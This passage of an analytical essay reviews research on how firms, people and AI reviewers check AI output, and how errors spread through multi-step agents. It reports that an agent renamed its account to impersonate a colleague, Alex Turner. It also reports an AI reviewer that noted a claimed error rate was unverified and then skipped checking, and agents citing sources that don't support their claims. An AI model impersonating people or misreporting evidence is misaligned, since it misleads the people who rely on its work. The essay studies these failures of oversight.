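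The two papers therefore disagree about whether firms check too little without intervention. The answer probably varies by industry, depending on how far an unchecked error can spread beyond the firm that made it.

### Losing the people who could check

A firm's decision today about routine work also affects who can review AI output in ten years. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, people build expertise through education and practice, and lose it at a steady rate. If AI takes over the routine work that juniors used to practise on, fewer of them become experts who can judge its output. The paper calls this the "missing junior loop".

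The model makes education and practice complements, so more of one only partly replaces the other. If they have equal weight and practice time halves, the inflow of new expertise falls by about 29%, and eventually the stock of expertise does too. In the model, verification time is inversely proportional to expertise, so it would rise by about 41%. In Lijo's example, a 5-minute search would then take about 7 minutes. This would raise the break-even error rate, below which firms stop checking, from 0.85% to 1.2%.

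No single firm has much reason to train future reviewers by paying juniors to do work an AI could do cheaply. The firm bears the whole cost, and the trained reviewer may leave for a competitor. This is the usual problem with paying for general training, but AI makes it worse by reducing the value of the work juniors do while they learn.

One shaky part of the argument is the claim that losing juniors raises the cost of verification. This holds only if wages rise less steeply than skill, or if scarcity drives up the pay of the remaining experts. The paper also considers the case where experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency, so that a more experienced reviewer is faster but costs more per check. Taken literally, that case implies that a less experienced workforce would make checking cheaper.

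*The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a related problem for people who already have the skill. They learn when they work through cases the AI gets wrong, and forget when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must handle at least this share of cases themselves:

forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

If the learning rate is ten times the forgetting rate, people must handle half of all cases to stay competent when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. They may also learn from checking correct outputs, but the required share still rises as the AI improves unless they learn as much from a correct output as from a failure. Under Lijo's rule, the firm should check less as the AI improves, even though its reviewers need to work on a larger share of cases to stay competent. A firm that expects to need human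 judgement again should therefore do some checks that cost more than they save at the time.

Neither mechanism requires weak links. A profession could lose its reviewers even if no piece of work depended on another, though weak links would make the loss more damaging.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also names several things that could reverse the decline. Realistic simulations could replace lost practice, and better monitoring tools could help experts review more in less time. Reliable records of how an output was made could make it easier to verify, while liability and insurance rules could make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. Simulation seems the most interesting, because the same AI that takes over junior work can also generate practice cases. But how much it would help depends on how well simulated practice replaces the real thing, and the paper assumes a value for that.

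### Workers who skip checks their employer wants

Even a firm that bears the whole loss from an error relies on employees who don't bear all of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker and the employer both want the task to succeed, but the employer usually has more at stake, and the worker bears the full burden of the effort.

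In the paper's main numerical example, handing a task to AI unchecked can leave the worker better off and the employer worse off. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. Suppose the task takes 3 units of effort by hand and the worker is poor at spotting AI errors. Handing it over unchecked saves the worker 3 units of effort but loses 1.4 through the lower success rate, for a net gain of 1.6. The employer saves 0.9 and loses 2.6, for a net loss of 1.7.

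A better AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose an easier task takes only 1 unit of effort by hand, and the AI succeeds at it 65% of the time. The worker does the task by hand, because handing it over would mean a loss of 1.4 from lower success. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, that loss falls to 0.7 and the worker hands the task over. The employer then saves 0.3 but loses 1.3, a net loss of 1 unit, even though no one has made a mistake or overestimated the AI.

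The switch is also sudden. For a given amount of checking, each additional task handed over changes the worker's payoff by the same amount, so the best share to hand over is either none or all. One worker may therefore delegate everything while another with nearly identical skills delegates nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount of delegation, some workers hand over only part of their tasks and the switch becomes more gradual. If workers also overestimate the AI, they delegate more than in the basic model.

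Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from one clinician reading chest X-rays. Across 38 cases, the clinician working alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With AI, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and spent about a third less time on each. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. These results fit the model, but data from one clinician can't show how common the pattern is, and the calculation assumes that the clinician chose the amount of checking rationally.

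Several changes could bring the worker's choice closer to the employer's. If the employer can observe checking, it can pay for it directly, and in the model even a small payment makes workers check in more situations. Raising the worker's reward for success is less dependable, because it helps with some workers but costs more than it brings in with others. Training can also help, and in the paper's example, teaching a weak worker to check better is usually a cheaper way to bring them up to standard than making them faster at the task. But a little training can backfire if it gives a worker enough confidence to delegate but not enough skill to catch most errors.

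The model covers a single task, so none of these results depend on weak links. Weak links would still raise the employer's stake in checking. If a failed step spoiled a product worth ten times as much and the worker's pay stayed the same, the worker would check as often as before, but each unchecked failure would cost the employer ten times as much.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

Employers often can't see how carefully someone has checked, so they may have to pay for accurate results and hope that this encourages careful work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which shows that this approach gets more expensive as AI improves. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox".

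Suppose a reviewer gets a bonus for each correct output, and a careful check takes 5 minutes and catches every error. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the check changes one output in ten, so the bonus must be worth at least 50 minutes of the reviewer's time to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, it must be worth at least 500 minutes. The employer also has to pay the bonus on almost every output, because nearly all are correct even without a check.

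*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Random spot checks of ordinary outputs don't solve the problem, because most of those outputs are correct. For more complicated payment schemes based on accuracy, the paper proves only that the cost must keep rising as p falls, at a rate that could be as slow as the logarithm of 1/p, so a clever scheme might reduce the problem considerably but can't remove it.

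A rough calculation with Lijo's numbers, which isn't in any of these papers, suggests how much this could matter. A check saves p × 590 minutes on average and the bonus costs 5/p minutes, so the check is worthwhile for the employer only if p is above about 9%, compared with 0.85% when the employer can see the reviewer working. If an escaped error wastes 60 minutes instead of 600, the threshold rises to about 32%. So linking steps, which increases the time lost to an error, still makes the employer more willing to pay for checking.

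These figures are probably too pessimistic for most workplaces. Yin and colleagues don't allow negative payments, so the employer can't fine a reviewer for missing an error. But the fear of losing a job or a professional licence can work like a large fine that the employer rarely has to impose. A bonus may also replace part of a salary the firm would have paid anyway. The problem seems most serious for casual online workers, who have little to lose from a missed error.

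According to Wharton, a firm in this position might delay adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Only the second option removes human review. In an earlier model by Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), an employer who wants people to make an effort is more likely to leave decisions to them and to invest less in the AI's reliability. When keeping people vigilant is expensive, firms can therefore slow automation as well as thin out review.

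Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in some AI outputs and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and a check takes 5 minutes, a bonus worth 100 minutes of the reviewer's time is enough to motivate checking. The bonuses average 5 minutes' worth per output, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes, although a firm with a very good AI may not have many.

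Firms can also make checking quicker, or direct it to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon stresses the value of knowing when to let the AI take a task and when to step in. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, adds that firms may do better to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the harder ones. People seem to shift their effort this way by themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people checking facts online made less effort when the AI was confident.

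Suppose an AI is confident about 80% of its drafts and errs in 0.5% of those and 8% of the rest, or 2% overall. Under Lijo's rule, reviewers who can't tell the two groups apart should spend about 4.3 minutes on every draft, and 0.85% of drafts will go out with an error. If they can tell them apart, they should skip the drafts the AI is confident about and spend about 11 minutes on each of the others. They then review only 20% of drafts, but average checking time falls to 2.2 minutes per draft and the share that go out with an error falls to about 0.57%. This only works if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well, and a firm has to audit some of the drafts it would otherwise skip to find out.

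## Experiments on people and AI systems that check AI work

If reviewers follow the break-even rule, they should check more carefully when the AI errs more often and when a missed error does more harm. Experiments can test this because the experimenter knows where the errors are and can set how common they are. Of the reviewers tested so far, an AI model has followed the rule most closely.

### An AI reviewer that does the sums

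Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs that another AI model had drafted. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some drafts, such as a number from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The figures came from accounts that companies filed after the models' training data ended, so the reviewer had to look them up, and a log recorded every lookup.

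The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if the draft has more than a 4.5% chance of containing an error.

Lijo ran 540 sessions. In 120 of them the reviewer knew the true error rate, and 96% of those reviews checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters checked nothing. At 5%, where the two options took nearly the same time, 54% checked everything, and at 10% or more all of them did. These choices were close to optimal, but a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, so at a 5% error rate one lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with checking nothing or everything.

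Lijo then misled the reviewer about the error rate. Of 40 drafts, 30% contained errors, and the reviewer caught them all when given the true rate. When told the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. Using the time values in the instructions, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later damage.

If the error rate had really been 3%, skipping the check would have been correct, because a full check takes 27 minutes and prevents an expected loss of only 18 minutes. The reviewer reasoned correctly from a wrong error rate. It also corrected the wrong figure in the draft every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described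 the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

These results come from one model with its costs written into its instructions, and they don't show how people behave. The checking was also unusually easy, because a reviewer can check a figure with one lookup but can't check a legal argument that way.

The experiment also shows that review can be wasteful. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter, the reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing this way cost 2.2 times as much as having the reviewer's model write the brief alone, and neither method let an error through.

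### Consultants and recruiters

The best-known experiment on people is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The journal version is recent, but the experiment used GPT-4, and the working paper dates from September 2023, according to HBS AI Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The experiment's accuracy figures therefore don't indicate how accurate current models are, but its findings about how people behaved may still apply.

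The researchers gave consultants a business case that looked like ordinary work but that GPT-4 handled badly:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 min |

The consultants who had some training in using the AI were the fastest and the least accurate. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if a wrong answer could be corrected in less than about 48 minutes, which isn't much longer than the whole task takes without AI.

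The consultants may have checked very little because they trusted GPT-4 too much, or because they had little to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment. In the second case, even consultants who knew exactly how unreliable GPT-4 was might have checked very little. Lijo points out that the published data can't separate these explanations, but that an experiment could if it varied the stakes or told participants the error rate.

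For an earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI. Only the recruiters with the weaker AI improved over time. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so it replaces their judgement instead of adding to it.

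Lijo's rule also predicts less effort with a better AI, but it doesn't predict worse decisions. A reviewer who knows the error rate and bears the full loss from a mistake should let through about as many errors as before, or fewer. The recruiters may have overrated the better AI or stopped paying attention. They may also have had little to lose from a bad choice, like the workers in Huang and colleagues' model.

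### Finding errors in an agent's work

AI agents carry out many steps by themselves and leave a record called a trace. The person who reviews the result at the end is the only checkpoint in an AI chain. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people do this review, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browsed the web to complete tasks.

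In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which made the total wrong even if everything else was right. This happened six times, and participants noticed it three times. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it" and carried on.

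The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who approved wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The list took longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. The study tested each format on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive.

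For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list and tested it on answers from an agent running GPT-5. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants approved a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the standard one. A firm that tracked only review times and reviewers' confidence would think the new interface had improved review.

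People missed errors even though half of the answers in that study were wrong. The suggested limit of five minutes per task may have contributed. Several participants said they wouldn't put in this much effort in everyday use, especially for low-stakes tasks. That fits the economic account, although what people say they would do is weak evidence.

### Changing what people earn

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the same idea as Huang and colleagues' model, that a worker can rationally rely on a less accurate AI to save effort. In their version, someone who wants to maximise their own payoff accepts the AI's answer instead of solving the problem alone if

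AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort cost ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

Higher stakes make the effort matter less. Suppose you would be right 80% of the time and the AI 75%, a wrong answer costs nothing, and the effort of doing the work yourself feels like losing 1p. Accepting the AI's answer is better if a correct answer earns 6p, but doing the work is better if it earns 60p.

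Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. The second group earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they solved the image themselves. The third group earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus if they solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
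|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but only the targeted one raised accuracy. Many people on the flat bonus chose to "solve" an image and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the money, so employers who pay for visible signs of review might get little actual review. The targeted bonus helped most on images where people tend to beat the AI, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%, but people also completed slightly fewer images.

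In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) changed the cost of being wrong. They asked people six obscure questions about films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, choosing ones that their AI nearly always got wrong. Some participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know.

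When people were reminded of the stakes before each question, the financial stakes reduced requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Among people with AI access, correct answers rose from 11% to 16% and "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8%. People without AI who faced the same stakes answered 27% of questions correctly and said "I don't know" to 41%. The researchers had expected AI access to weaken the effect of the stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no clear evidence that it did.

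Over-trust explains these results better than saving effort does. The figures imply that people with both AI and stakes gave wrong answers about 76% of the time and lost roughly 6 cents per question. They would have done better by declining every question, which takes hardly any effort. In another experiment, which had no stakes, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. However, the AI was wrong by design and participants couldn't learn this during the task, so the results probably exaggerate how badly people would do with an AI they use every day.

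Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. In an experiment with 450 participants, one group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. These people rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the group with neither pay nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad. But they still accepted most of the wrong advice, and because they received pay and feedback together, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

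Shaw and Nave also tested a 30-second time limit. It reduced accuracy on problems with AI help from 52% to 39%, but people who consulted the AI followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72% of cases) as without it (75%). If they had been weighing the time that checking takes against its benefits, they should have followed the AI more often when time was short.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't always make them more accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy neither significantly improved human raters' overall accuracy nor reduced their over-reliance on AI help, though it seemed to help on some harder examples. But Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes, and Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which people who were accountable for their accuracy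 relied less on automated aids.

People seem to respond more strongly to payment for effort than to payment for accuracy. That would fit the contracting problem Wharton describes, in which a bonus for correct output gives people little reason to check a good AI. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

### When errors are rare

The main alternative to the economic explanation is that people are bad at finding rare things, even when they want to find them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have found the effect in searches of baggage scans and mammograms, including among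 medical professionals in clinics. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become less willing to say that a target is there.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining the judgements of several people labelling data for AI systems usually reduced misses, but not in a condition where individuals missed more than half of the rare cases. If most reviewers overlook the same error, a majority vote won't correct it.

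Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, even if their attention hasn't failed. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who checks optimally misses about 8.5% of errors when the AI errs in 10% of drafts, and about 42% when it errs in 2%, because a long search is less worthwhile when an error is less likely. The total number of missed errors can still fall as the miss rate rises. In Wolfe and colleagues' figures, people missed a target in about 3.5% of all images when targets were common, but in only 0.3% when they were rare.

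Kunar and colleagues report that forcing people to slow down did little to reduce the effect, which suggests that people aren't just hurrying. Rewarding correct responses and penalising misses did reduce it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* likewise found that financial rewards weaken the effect, so at least part of it depends on incentives.

Kunar and colleagues tried cheaper ways to motivate people with no medical training, who searched mammograms for cancers that appeared in 4% of them. Some participants received false feedback that they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without didn't measurably improve. In another experiment, emphasising the medical importance of the task reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped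 in a search for letters but not in the mammogram task.

Planted targets can help too, but perhaps less broadly than an employer would hope. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added searches with known targets and told people afterwards whether they had found them. People then missed fewer rare targets. They had become better at noticing the features of the planted targets, and eye tracking showed that they didn't inspect more items. The benefit was mostly limited to targets of the same kind. This is evidence for a known risk of Yin and colleagues' proposal, that reviewers learn to find only the kinds of errors an employer plants.

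### Fatigue and lost skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. When an agent keeps asking for permission, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, people who leave the work to the agent also get less practice at the reasoning they need to judge that work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that more capable machines leave their operators less prepared to step in.

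If Mitchell and colleagues are right, higher pay may help a tired reviewer concentrate for an afternoon but won't quickly restore skills lost over a year. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, hasty approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even less likely.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan with many steps while an agent carries it out. The second task does seem harder, but that doesn't show that people can't learn it. Their position paper contains no new experiment, and its evidence on AI includes self-reports and studies of other kinds of work. They also address incentives, recommending that employers remove output targets that discourage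 scrutiny.

### Telling a rational cut from a lapse

A reviewer who spends less time on each output may be saving effort sensibly, overrating the AI, or losing concentration. The three explanations predict different responses to changes in the work:

| Change | Sensible saving | Over-trust | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed error costs the reviewer more | Checks more | Checks more, but still too little | Little improvement |
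| The reviewer learns the true error rate | No change | Checks more | Little improvement |
| The session gets longer, with the same pay and error rate | No change | No change | Misses more |

Raising the stakes is the sharpest test of whether reviewers cut effort rationally. Under Lijo's rule, doubling the net cost of an escaped error should halve the number of escapes, as long as checking is still worthwhile. If reviewers know the stakes and the error rate but miss as many errors as before, they probably aren't cutting effort rationally. The test is imperfect because Kunar and colleagues' results suggest that higher stakes can also make people concentrate.

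Recording where reviewers look also helps. If a reviewer never opens the page with the error, the problem is too little checking, which could be rational or due to over-trust. If the reviewer studies the page and still approves it, a lapse or lack of skill is more likely. By this test, every error that Lijo's AI reviewer missed came from too little checking.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers monitor similar things at work, such as whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. This seems more informative than review time alone. A reviewer who skims product descriptions but slows down for drug doses is probably making a sensible choice, unlike one who skims both. They acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Reviewers may also learn to produce whatever behaviour it measures.

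The experiments so far suggest that reduced review has a mix of causes, with over-trust in AI playing a large part. People respond to financial incentives, which counts against the idea that attention fails whatever the incentives. But they also follow wrong advice even when it costs them money, so a rational decision to review less is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

None of these experiments tested weak links by varying how much of the work one error spoils. A researcher could ask people to review briefs that each contain ten figures. In one version, reviewers who missed an error would lose the payment for the whole brief, and in another they would lose only the payment for that figure. If people understand complementarity, they should check more in the first version, especially when the other figures are likely to be right. A third version could make each minute of checking delay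 later briefs. If the delay reduced checking enough to cancel out the increase seen in the first version, this would be direct evidence that linked production can thin out review.

### From reviewers to firms

Even that experiment would leave out the firm's decision about how much human review to use. In most of these studies, the researcher has a person see every output and measures how carefully that person looks. A firm can remove the person, have them review one output in five, or buy an automated reviewer. Experiments on individual reviewers therefore provide much more evidence about declines in attention than about declines in the share of outputs that people review.

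Firms can also correct problems that go uncorrected in an hour-long experiment. A manager who discovers that reviewers trust the AI too much can retrain them, publish the error rate or add a second check. Employees also have a reputation and a job to protect, while most participants stood to lose only a few pence. But an employee may review AI output for months, which leaves much more time to get bored and lose skill.

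The errors in these experiments were also far more common than a firm would usually tolerate. Half of the agents' answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study were wrong, as were nearly all of the AI's answers about films. The decision to stop checking matters most when errors are rare, but rare errors are expensive to study. At an error rate of 0.5%, a researcher would need about 10,000 reviews to observe how people handle 50 natural errors. Few laboratories could pay for that many reviews, though a large company may do them within weeks.

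## How errors spread through multi-step AI work

Kremer's model multiplies the success rates of the steps, which is correct only if a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. In AI agents, one mistake makes another much more likely. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 agent runs. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

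The software figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong over a long run. If mistakes at that rate were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs (the average length) would contain no mistakes. Because mistakes cluster, the share is about 43%. Treating mistakes as independent therefore overstates how many runs are faulty and understates how many mistakes the faulty runs contain.

Clustering should help a reviewer, since finding one error can lead to the others. But the end of the run is a poor place to start looking, because the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed runs in these two fields.

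### Finding where an error started

Deep-research systems use several AI agents to search the web and write long reports with citations. Typically a searcher summarises web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems on 20 research questions.

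One way to trace an error starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. An AI judge looks only at the material available to the agent that wrote the sentence. It checks whether that material supports the sentence, whether the supporting passages had citations, and whether the agent carried those citations over. If any check fails, the judge attributes the error to that agent. Otherwise, it moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the checks until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page. On 50 sentences that people had also labelled, the judge's verdict on a single agent's work matched theirs 76% of the time.

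| System | Agent | Agent's sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors blamed on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | none |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (writes chapters) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | none |
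| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

Many errors reached the reader. Among sentences that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7% in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and only 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its final errors were claims that the agent's material didn't support, compared with about 31% for AI-Q and 11% for MS-Agent. The other errors in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports were mostly missing or incomplete citations, which are less serious because the claim itself may be true.

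AI-Q's researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator but gets much less of the blame. One reason is that the final report leaves out some of what the researcher writes. Another is that the method works backwards and stops at the first agent it finds with a mistake. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method blames the orchestrator. The last column therefore shows where the latest mistake happened, which isn't always where the problem began.

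Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model read 95 failed runs and mark the first fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but the response never fixed the error.

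Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Because the study covered only failed runs, its figures can't show how often agents fix their mistakes.

### Does success fall geometrically?

If an agent were equally likely to fail at every moment, one that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It predicts that the task length an agent can handle 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can handle 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, had found a larger gap, with the 80% length a quarter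 to a sixth of the 50% length. Ord later concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on easy tasks and 80% of the time on hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. It completes about 51% of ten-step tasks and 41% of twenty-step tasks, so an agent that has survived ten steps has about an 82% chance of surviving ten more. Its success rate is higher over the second ten steps because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though its reliability on each kind of task never changes.

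Running the same task several times helps separate these explanations. If the risk is constant within a task, two successes in two attempts should be as common as one success on tasks twice as long. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the risk falls. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, double successes were more common than they would be under a constant risk, which suggests that the risk rises. Results from the newer release depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The older release's result might only mean that long tasks are harder for AI in ways that human time doesn't capture.

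In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the length of artificial tasks directly. Out of three possible shapes, a geometric decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Both independent and clustered errors can produce this curve, so the fit does not show that errors are independent. In Rahman and colleagues' software data, for example, the chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is roughly 0.97 to the power n, whatever happens after the first mistake.

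Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, as it would if runs that go wrong tend to stay wrong. As tasks got longer, some success rates fell much faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. One model followed 8-link chains correctly 87% of the time. At a constant error rate, it would have followed 16-link chains correctly about 76% of the time, but the actual figure was 13%. The models were fairly old and weak, so the shapes of the curves are more informative than the success rates.

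### When agents repair their own mistakes

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Multiplying gives a 36% chance that all 20 are right. If the agent repairs four in five of its errors before they do any damage, only 1% of steps stay wrong and the chance of success rises to 82%. Success therefore depends on the share of steps that are still wrong at the end, which can be far below the share that were wrong at first.

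In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs, of which the agents repaired 725, or 52%. The repair rate was 54.8% in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. In the 20-step example, a 52% repair rate gives a 61% chance of success, and Sonnet 4.5's rate gives 71%.

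Rahman and colleagues report a lower figure, with agents recovering in only 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. But they count only decisions that lead away from a solution as mistakes, and they count a run as a recovery only if the agent completes the whole task. Duan and colleagues also count smaller slips, such as typing into the wrong box, which an agent can repair and still fail the task. Small models probably do worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) found errors in 79% and 96% of one small model's runs on two benchmarks, with limited recovery.

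The working environment seems to matter as much as the agent. In Rahman and colleagues' software tasks, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem. In computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of them. The researchers treat this comparison as preliminary.

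Repairing only some errors didn't seem to help. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. This is what you'd expect from weak links, but it isn't proof, because a partly repaired run must contain at least two errors, and such runs may involve harder tasks.

Self-repair also makes human review less valuable. If the 20-step product is worth $1,000 and the agent repairs nothing, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in one step adds about $15. If the agent already repairs four in five errors, the same reviewer adds less than $7. A firm with such an agent has a sound reason to check less, provided it has measured how often the agent repairs its errors.

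### A second checker with the same blind spots

A firm can also have other AI models check the work, and automated review is spreading quickly. Suppose an AI author makes an error in 10% of its outputs, and two AI reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.4% of outputs go out with an error (10% × 20% × 20%). If both miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure is 2%. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, it is 1.2%.

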